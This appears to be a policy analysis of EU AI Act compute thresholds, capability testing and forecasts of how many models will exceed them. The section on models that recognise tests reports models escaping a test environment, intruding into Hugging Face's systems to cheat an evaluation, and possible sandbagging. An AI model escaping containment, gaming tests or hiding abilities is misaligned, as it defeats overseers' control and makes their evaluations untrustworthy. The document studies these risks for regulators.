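Scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, although that number was generally higher for newer models. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, outscored it throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model also gained about five times as much from additional reasoning. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of using tools while talking to customers.

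These results probably understate what someone could do with a smaller model, because they leave out running the model repeatedly and selecting among its answers. Villalobos and Atkinson found that this technique could replace more training compute than any other they studied. The results may also overstate the importance of training compute, because the groups mix models of different ages and some of the advantage could come from better methods. The training-compute figures for most closed models are also estimates.

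### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. Until then, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each new whole-number version. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

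Epoch AI attributes the change to new post-training techniques for reasoning, which allowed companies to cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a company could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

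OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments, and was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. The comparison covers only the final training runs. Once experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

A threshold between the training-compute totals of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and missed GPT-5. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP avoids this problem, because Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On that estimate, GPT-5 would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while GPT-4.5 could be above it. OpenAI has not disclosed either total. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which counts toward the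 thresholds, and how much comes from the longer reasoning it does for users, which does not.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. It cited an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra did.

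### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games. The model receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the games with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test.

With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize reported scores and total costs for different settings of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

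| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores differ by 37 percentage points, although the model and its training compute were the same. The better result also cost less. On the games that the model solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The improvement therefore came from better memory rather than more computation.

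OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

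A legal limit on inference compute would have restricted the weaker setup more readily than the stronger one here, because the stronger one used less compute. The choice of harness also affects the results of any capability test a regulator relies on.

### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord argues that extra inference compute can undermine training-compute thresholds. In his example, someone takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, uses 10,000 times more inference compute than usual, and gets the performance of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The model is below both the European and American thresholds but performs like one well above them.

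The exchange rate in this example is plausible. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a thousandfold saving in training compute would take about 16,000 times more inference, which is close to Ord's figure. But Ruiloba Portilla measured only a tenfold saving, and there is little evidence that the rate holds over a factor of 1,000, except for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Ord accepts that performance reaches a plateau, but notes that companies are finding ways to raise that plateau. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

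The compute needed for each task limits how widely people can use such a capability. If each task takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A model that needs this much compute is also less useful to someone who steals its parameters, because the thief still has to pay to run it. Ord points out that these limits do not help much against a person who needs only a few very good answers, such as information about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Heavy inference makes more models capable enough to be dangerous for that purpose.

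The cost also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, so a $50,000 task could cost $500 two years later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the price. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index falls much faster, by a median factor of 73 a year, but the estimates vary widely. High prices therefore delay widespread use of a capability by perhaps a year or two.

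The better defence of thresholds is that models with large training runs also benefit from inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the highest scores require a lot of both training and inference compute, and Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably still be those with large training runs. A threshold can therefore still give early warning. Villalobos and Atkinson add that testers can use heavy inference on today's models to anticipate which capabilities will later be cheap enough for everyone. But once a capability exists, inference gives users of smaller models another way to reach it.

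Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about a second route that Ord describes. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Nobody has shown publicly that it works over many rounds for language models, and Ord takes this as a reason for doubt. Under the EU's rules, this inference would count as training compute, so a model produced this way on a large scale should exceed the threshold. But Ord warns that a company could keep improving models for internal use without outsiders knowing, since the EU's oversight depends on a company placing a model on the market.

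### What the laws require

None of the existing thresholds includes computation by users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of the three addresses inference. The California and New York thresholds also count only training compute.

The EU takes inference into account after it has classified a model. According to Ord, the code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to consider inference compute when they assess risks. This requirement prevents a developer from testing a model only on quick answers when customers can pay for long reasoning. It does not cover a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission classifies that model individually.

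A company that builds an agent around another developer's model may also escape the rules for modified models. Tools, memory and repeated attempts require no training, so the agent could be far more capable than the original model without using any of the one-third allowance.

### Whether a regulator could count inference

A law could set a limit on the total compute used to run a model, but that total mostly reflects the model's popularity. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens a day for its users. It would perform 2 × 10^23 operations a day and pass 10^25 in 50 days, even if every answer was short and harmless.

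A limit on the compute used for each task would come closer to what matters, but the amounts can be very small. Increasing the compute for a 1,000-token answer from the same model 10,000-fold brings it to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is one five-millionth of the EU's training threshold. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about 84 minutes, and no register of large clusters would reveal it. A user could also divide the attempts among several accounts or cloud companies, because independent attempts do not need fast connections between chips.

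Timing is also a problem, because a developer can plan its training compute but can't know in advance how much inference compute its customers will use on a task. If the model's parameters can be downloaded, the developer may never find out.

Providers of closed models count tokens because they charge for them. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. This finding assumes a cooperative provider and users without great resources. Ansari considers none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five. Even where monitoring is possible, officials would have to examine individual customers' requests, which intrudes on privacy far more than counting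 the chips in a training run.

To avoid monitoring users, Ord suggests that a law could keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose developers have post-trained them for heavy inference. A regulator could check both thresholds with the same records but would find it harder to decide which models had been post-trained this way. Ord acknowledges that the extra condition would make the boundary less clear. Because many developers now train their models to reason at length, the lower threshold could also end up applying to most new models.

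## Correcting misclassified models with capability tests

Training compute overstates a model's capability if the developer wasted a large training run, and understates it if a small model learned most of its skills from a larger one. The AI Act lets the European Commission correct both kinds of error one model at a time. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, and the Commission can add a model trained with less. Either correction needs evidence of what the model can do, which is harder to collect and easier to dispute than a compute figure.

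### Arguing against the classification

Under Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, a developer may submit arguments with its notification that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the developer fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

A developer's most direct argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, who should report the model's benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, a forecast of them. The Commission strongly advises developers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture and size, how they selected the training data, and which tools they expect the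 model to use. It then judges whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a better case than one trained with 10^26.

A developer may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument. If a model could explain how to grow a pathogen but refuses to, the risk still exists and the developer has to keep managing it. The case is harder if the developer removed all virology papers from the training data. It could argue that the model therefore lacks the capability, and the guidelines give this some support by listing data selection among the relevant facts.

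The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it first shows the developer a draft decision, gives it access to the file and lets it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it provided turns out to have been misleading. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

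### A weak model above the threshold

Suppose a company plans a language model with 60 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Much of the text is repetitive customer correspondence in 30 languages. Based on small test models, the company forecasts that the finished model will correctly answer 55% of questions on a science benchmark on which the leading models score more than 90%. It sends this forecast to the Commission before training starts.

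On 5,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 59 and ends on day 76. If the Commission accepts the arguments before day 59, the company presumably never has the systemic-risk duties. If it accepts them on day 100, the company has had the duties for about six weeks. If it rejects them, the duties that began on day 59 continue. If the finished model scores 80% instead of 55%, the company has to report this, and the Commission may reverse an earlier acceptance.

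The forecast of a model's test scores is the weak point, because scores on a single benchmark often change unevenly with scale, as Lourie, Hu and Cho found, and a forecast for one benchmark can easily be wrong. An average over many benchmarks is more predictable. A cautious official would wait for the finished model's results, and the company would remain subject to the duties in the meantime.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so as the leading models improve, more developers can argue that theirs are far behind. The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few such cases. But the median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. If the developers of half of them make this argument, the Commission will have more than 80 cases to decide.

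A model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission has no obvious way to lose its classification later. Developers can request a reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated individually. On a literal reading, a model classified through the compute presumption keeps its status however far it falls behind newer models.

### Designating a model below the threshold

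The Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, and it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces.

| Criterion | Where the evidence comes from |
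|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Size or quality of the training data | The developer |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | The developer's records or outside estimates |
| Types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences | The product itself |
| Benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | Tests |
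| Reach in the EU market | The developer's business customers |
| Number of registered end-users | The developer |

The annex gives its criteria no weights or minimum scores, and a recital calls for an overall assessment. The criteria for parameters, data and compute mostly measure size, and a distilled model that the threshold has missed will look modest by those measures. The case will therefore depend on tests, unless the model has very many users. Tests can cover gains that a training-compute total leaves out, because the testing criterion includes the tools a model has access to. The European Commission also names "scaffolding" (programs built around a model) as one way a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk.

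Under Article 51 of the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk category whether or not it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model is below the threshold but matches the leading models should therefore, in principle, notify the Commission without waiting for a designation. But under the Commission's guidelines, the only triggers for notification are the compute threshold and a similar one for modified models, until the Commission specifies others. A developer below the threshold can therefore skip notification with little risk of a fine.

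Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that if a developer crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the developer for failing to notify it. If the Commission instead designates a model on the basis of Annex XIII, the duties begin only when it informs the developer.

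### The scientific panel

The panel is the Act's main source of outside warnings. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for classification. Of these two grounds for an alert, Article 52 mentions only the first as a basis for designation. The difference may not matter much, since the Commission can act on its own initiative once the panel has pointed out a model.

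*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve for two years and may not work for any AI provider. An alert must describe the facts, give reasons and have the votes of a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, ask for safeguards or close the alert. It can extend this period by asking for more information.

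Panel members can also ask the Commission to obtain a company's documents. At least a third of the panel must support the request, and the member in charge must show that the task is impossible without the documents. Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the same task may read them. These rules protect trade secrets, but they make it hard for the panel to investigate a closed model based only on a suspicion. Members can prepare an alert much more easily for a model they can download and test themselves.

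### A strong model below the threshold

Consider an open-weight model with 30 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer then trained it on a larger model's answers to programming problems. On general benchmarks it is about six months behind the leaders, but in panel members' tests it finds and exploits software flaws as well as any model on the market. A designation might take:

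- six weeks for panel members to test the model, write an alert and vote
- two weeks for the AI Office to consider it
- four weeks for the developer to answer a request for information
- six weeks for the Commission to evaluate the model
- four weeks for the developer to respond to a draft decision.

The total is 22 weeks, or about five months. Only the two-week limit comes from the rules, and the other periods are guesses. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattacks by four to seven months, which suggests that other developers could release similar models before the Commission finished. The designated developer would take on the systemic-risk duties, but securing the parameters would achieve little after thousands of people had copied them.

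The developer could also reasonably object that its model is behind the leaders in general, since Annex XIII leaves open whether matching them in one dangerous skill makes a model's capabilities "equivalent". The Commission would probably argue that it does, since the criteria mention specific inputs such as biological sequences. The developer could request a reassessment after six months if it had new and detailed reasons, for example that the leading models had moved far ahead.

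### Whether anyone has used these routes

It is unclear whether any developer has successfully contested its classification, or whether the European Commission has designated a model below the threshold. The scientific panel's experts took office only in June 2026 and were still discussing the scope of their initial work on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from test environments. The account of the meeting mentions no alerts or designations.

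Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the list exists. A public list would help companies that build on a model learn which duties its developer has, and would let researchers check the Commission's decisions against public benchmarks. It would not show every correction, because a model that left the category after a successful argument would be missing from the list, just like a model that had never reached 10^25 FLOP.

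### What a capability test requires

To find out whether a model is dangerous, a tester has to start with a threat scenario: who might do harm, which step the model would help with, and how well that person could manage without it. The EU's code of practice lists four areas that developers must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

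Tests for these areas differ greatly in quality. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. In one manipulation test, a model tries to persuade another AI model to transfer money, which is weak evidence of its ability to manipulate people. Vanschoren also cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, many of which contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

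The tester then needs access to the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model, but the public uses a closed model through a service that blocks dangerous requests. A test run through that service would partly measure its filters, so the Commission would probably have to use its power to request access.

To draw out a model's full ability, the tester also has to write good instructions, supply tools and let the model work for long enough. An evaluator who had tried only the weaker of ARC Prize's two harnesses would have seriously underestimated GPT-6 Astra. In a rebuttal, such an underestimate benefits the developer, who has the most experience with the model and little reason to look for a better setup.

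Classifying a model from its test result requires a cut-off score. Because the Act's standard is relative, the tester has to run the leading models under the same conditions, including those that belong to other companies. Someone must also decide how close the model's score has to be to theirs, because the Act sets no margin. If the leaders solve 80% of the tasks and the model solves 65%, the Act doesn't settle whether it "matches" them.

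Experts have to interpret the score. For example, a biologist can judge whether correct answers about a virus would help a novice in a laboratory, where many of the difficulties are practical. Vanschoren concludes that no single method is sufficient and points to the range of methods in the code of practice, such as question sets, red-teaming, simulations and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help.

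Such experts also have to be independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop, attended by experts from 19 organisations, where the AI Office presented a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. The AI Office describes its position as provisional.

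### How far results can vary

Even a well-designed test can give an imprecise result if the tester runs it only a few times. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. If it had failed all ten times, the interval would still have extended to 31%.

This matters most for a developer who wants to show that its model lacks an ability. To rule out a success rate above 1% at the same level of confidence, a tester would need about 370 consecutive failures. Even a 1% rate matters because a user can make many attempts. A regulator trying to prove that a model has an ability needs only a few clear successes.

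The scoring rules can change a result even more than the sample size. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

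A tester can count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and each choice has a rationale. Counting it as a failure seems right because the model did not do the task as intended. But finding a way around the rules may itself take skill, and an attacker would not care how the model got the result. METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24 depending on the scoring rule, and a regulatory cut-off of 40 hours would have fallen between them.

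### Models that recognise tests

Cheating on a test suggests that a model has recognised it as a test. In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, they did this to cheat on the evaluation. METR investigated in August and concluded that the models seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, the models knew they were being scored and acted on it.

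The models in this incident were trying to do better on a test, but a regulator would worry more about a model that deliberately did worse to hide dangerous abilities. The incident makes that possibility harder to dismiss, because a model has to recognise a test before it can hold back, and these models recognised one. It is not evidence that models actually hide abilities.

A developer could also deliberately lower a model's score by training it to fail certain questions. Vanschoren calls for safeguards against both inflated scores and "strategic underperformance" by developers. Keeping some questions secret, as the industry group MLCommons does in its AI Luminate benchmark, prevents a developer from training on those exact questions, but a model could still recognise the general form of a test. To check for this, evaluators could disguise test tasks as ordinary requests, or train a copy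 of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. The second check requires access to the model's parameters or the developer's cooperation.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

Testing every model this thoroughly would be too expensive, so researchers have looked for a cheaper first step. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six outside studies on classifying models under the Act, including Erben and colleagues' study of training compute and another on identifying high-impact capabilities. None of the studies is the Commission's official position.

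Vanschoren's study in the same collection proposes two stages of testing. All general-purpose models would first take a relatively cheap set of benchmarks. Evaluators would use the results to estimate general capability, based on the pattern of scores across many existing models, an approach similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first stage would also include efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum score, and those intended for sensitive fields such as medicine, would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers.

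The general score and the safety tests would both count towards classification, because a model can be highly capable without being especially dangerous, and vice versa. Expert groups would set the minimum score and keep the benchmarks current. Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks every six months, since a fixed test soon becomes too easy for leading models.

Vanschoren's own reasoning shows a weakness in the first stage. A model with a modest general score could still be good at attacking computer networks, but the first-stage tests would look for warning signs only in manipulation and loss of control. Such a model would not be given the cyber tests unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. The open-weight model in the earlier example might go undetected if the minimum score were high. Adding a few inexpensive cyber and biology questions to the first stage would reduce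 this risk.

Combining scores creates a further difficulty. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the related question of when a model is general-purpose at all. They would test four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They compare several ways of averaging the results and do not recommend a particular one. For a model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 30, the choice makes a large difference:

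- arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 90 + 30) ÷ 4 = 75
- geometric mean: (90 × 90 × 90 × 30)^(1/4) = 68
- harmonic mean: 4 ÷ (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30) = 60.

With a cut-off of 70, the model qualifies under the arithmetic mean but fails under the geometric and harmonic means. Those two penalise a weak area more, which suits a definition based on general ability. They could be a mistake for systemic risk, because poor results in three areas do not make a model safer in the fourth. Burden and colleagues do not set a cut-off, and they argue that regulators should keep revising it. They designed their approach to stay relevant for only about two years.

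### The work compared with a compute check

| | Compute check | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator needs | A few figures from the developer's records | The model, preferably without filters, and a good program to run it with |
| Earliest date | Before training, from the plan | After training, apart from forecasts |
| Staff | Someone who understands training runs | Programmers and experts in each danger |
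| Spread between honest results | Usually a factor of two at most | A factor of 24 in METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How a developer could cheat | By understating chips or tokens consistently | By making the model fail, or by testing it badly |
| How long the result stays valid | Until further training adds compute | Until someone finds a better way to use the model, or the leaders move ahead |

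The difference in work matters because the Commission has few people. Stan puts the unit responsible at 36 staff. If a full evaluation occupied four people for six weeks, and all 36 did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could complete 66 evaluations a year. Evaluating the 165 models in the forecast would take them two and a half years, even if they tested no models below the threshold. If a compute check took one person three days, the same staff could check all 165 in under three weeks.

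The computing needed for capability tests also costs money, though little compared with training. ARC Prize spent up to $50,000 on a single setup of one benchmark, so a regulator that tested a model for several dangers, with several setups for each, could easily spend hundreds of thousands of dollars.

For open-weight models, capability is in some ways easier to check than training compute. An outside body still needs the developer's figures or records to check the compute, but anyone with enough chips can run the published model and test what it can do. The models that most often match older leading models with less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, are open-weight, so the Commission could start looking for candidates for designation without requesting access.

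## Revising the number or adding other criteria

The more models a threshold misclassifies, the more individual cases the European Commission has to decide. The Commission can reduce that work by changing the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the figure of 10^25 FLOP when technical progress means the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. But there are good reasons both to raise the figure and to lower it.

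### Why the pressures conflict

A threshold meant to cover a given capability has to fall as better methods let developers reach that capability with less compute. If the threshold is meant to cover only the largest training runs, it has to rise as those runs grow. Erben and colleagues give two more reasons to raise it: a regulator can assess only a limited number of models, and a model that was once dangerous may become less so as people build defences, sometimes with the help of other AI models.

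A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of capability soon differs widely from one meant to keep pace with the largest training runs. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to cover the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs has to rise from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP over the same three years, more than 3,000 times the lower figure.

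The lower number would cover a large part of the industry. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed reaches 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in about 11 days. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs this small would also be much harder for inspectors to detect than runs that occupy tens of thousands of chips.

Adaptation is a weaker guide to setting the threshold, because nobody has a unit for it and it happens at different speeds in different fields. A software company may repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it, while a health service needs much longer to prepare for a new pathogen. A regulator could reasonably decide that a model no longer poses much of a cyber risk but still poses a biological one, yet it couldn't treat the two risks differently with a single compute threshold.

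Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If the regulator wants to learn early about new abilities, it needs to see the most advanced models and can let the number rise. Erben and colleagues favour this aim and would use the threshold to identify the top 10 to 20 models. If the regulator wants safeguards on every model with a given dangerous ability, the number has to fall.

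The AI Act partly supports both aims. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suits a rising threshold. But its duties include security and incident reporting, which remain useful as long as a model can do serious harm, even after better models appear.

### How many models exceed the threshold now

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It puts two of them above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Adding Grok 4 and GPT-5, which have separate estimates, brings the totals to 35 models above 10^25 and three above 10^26. The true totals in late 2026 are almost certainly higher, though how much higher is unclear.

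According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch's data showed 12 models above 10^25 FLOP on 20 April 2026 and more than 30 in May. Epoch had already counted 30 a year earlier, so the figure of 12 must have left out some known models, and the difference between the April and May figures is poor evidence of a sudden rise.

Even the count of 33 depends on a lot of guesswork. Epoch rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so an error within the Commission's 30% margin could mean they are actually below the threshold.

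When a language model's developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then takes the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. A regulator also can't use these estimates to test whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

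### Forecasts to 2028

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made the most detailed forecast, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute available for AI, using a median growth rate of 4.1 times a year, and assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

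The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three forecast columns are running totals, and the last covers only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
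| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays at about 15. As a rough calculation, suppose the largest model takes 16% of the year's training compute, about the middle of the range Kumar and Manning assumed. If these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average 39% of the largest model's compute, or about 6% of the total. Together they use 90% of the total, so there are about 15 of them. Because the calculation uses only shares of the total, the result stays the same however fast total compute grows.

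The stable number therefore depends largely on the assumption about the largest model's share. If that share were 5%, the same calculation would give 46 models, and at 50%, about five. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train models near the frontier, which would raise the number.

The forecasters tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their data also cover only "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best at some task, so the medians are probably too low. However, the forecasts could overcount models available in the EU, because they include some that Chinese developers may never offer there.

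Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar results by a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many models will come close to that size. Its median estimate is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models, if the largest cluster costs $30 billion, to 528, if it costs $1 trillion and many more companies train large models. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the first ones implied an unreasonable demand for electricity. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

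Only three models have known estimates above 10^26, a count at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Developers may have trained fewer huge models than expected because they turned to reasoning and post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. They may also have disclosed less.

A regulator's workload depends more on the number of new models each year than on the running total. Based on the median forecasts, about 32 new models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The Commission's 36 staff could complete roughly 66 evaluations a year if they did nothing else, but they have other work, older models need retesting, and the high end of the forecast is 105 new models in 2028. Limited staff is therefore a good argument for a higher threshold, but a weaker one than it appears from the total of 165.

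### Raising the number to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably don't pose systemic risks. Epoch's list supports their claim about the number of models. At the higher threshold, 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates would drop out, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and both models from Mistral, the only developer on the list headquartered in the EU.

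A higher threshold is also slightly easier to enforce, because larger training runs are harder to hide. California and New York already use 10^26 operations, so if the threshold matched theirs, developers could prepare one calculation for all three laws, apart from small differences in what each law counts.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP already misses important models, including GPT-5 if Epoch's speculative estimate is right. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can still designate a model individually, so the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. But designation is slow and apparently untried, and raising the threshold would move the burden of proof for models like GPT-5 from the developer to the Commission.

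Raising the threshold tenfold would also reduce the number of covered models only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median projection is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, almost the same as their median of 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. The increase would therefore delay reaching that number by about two years.

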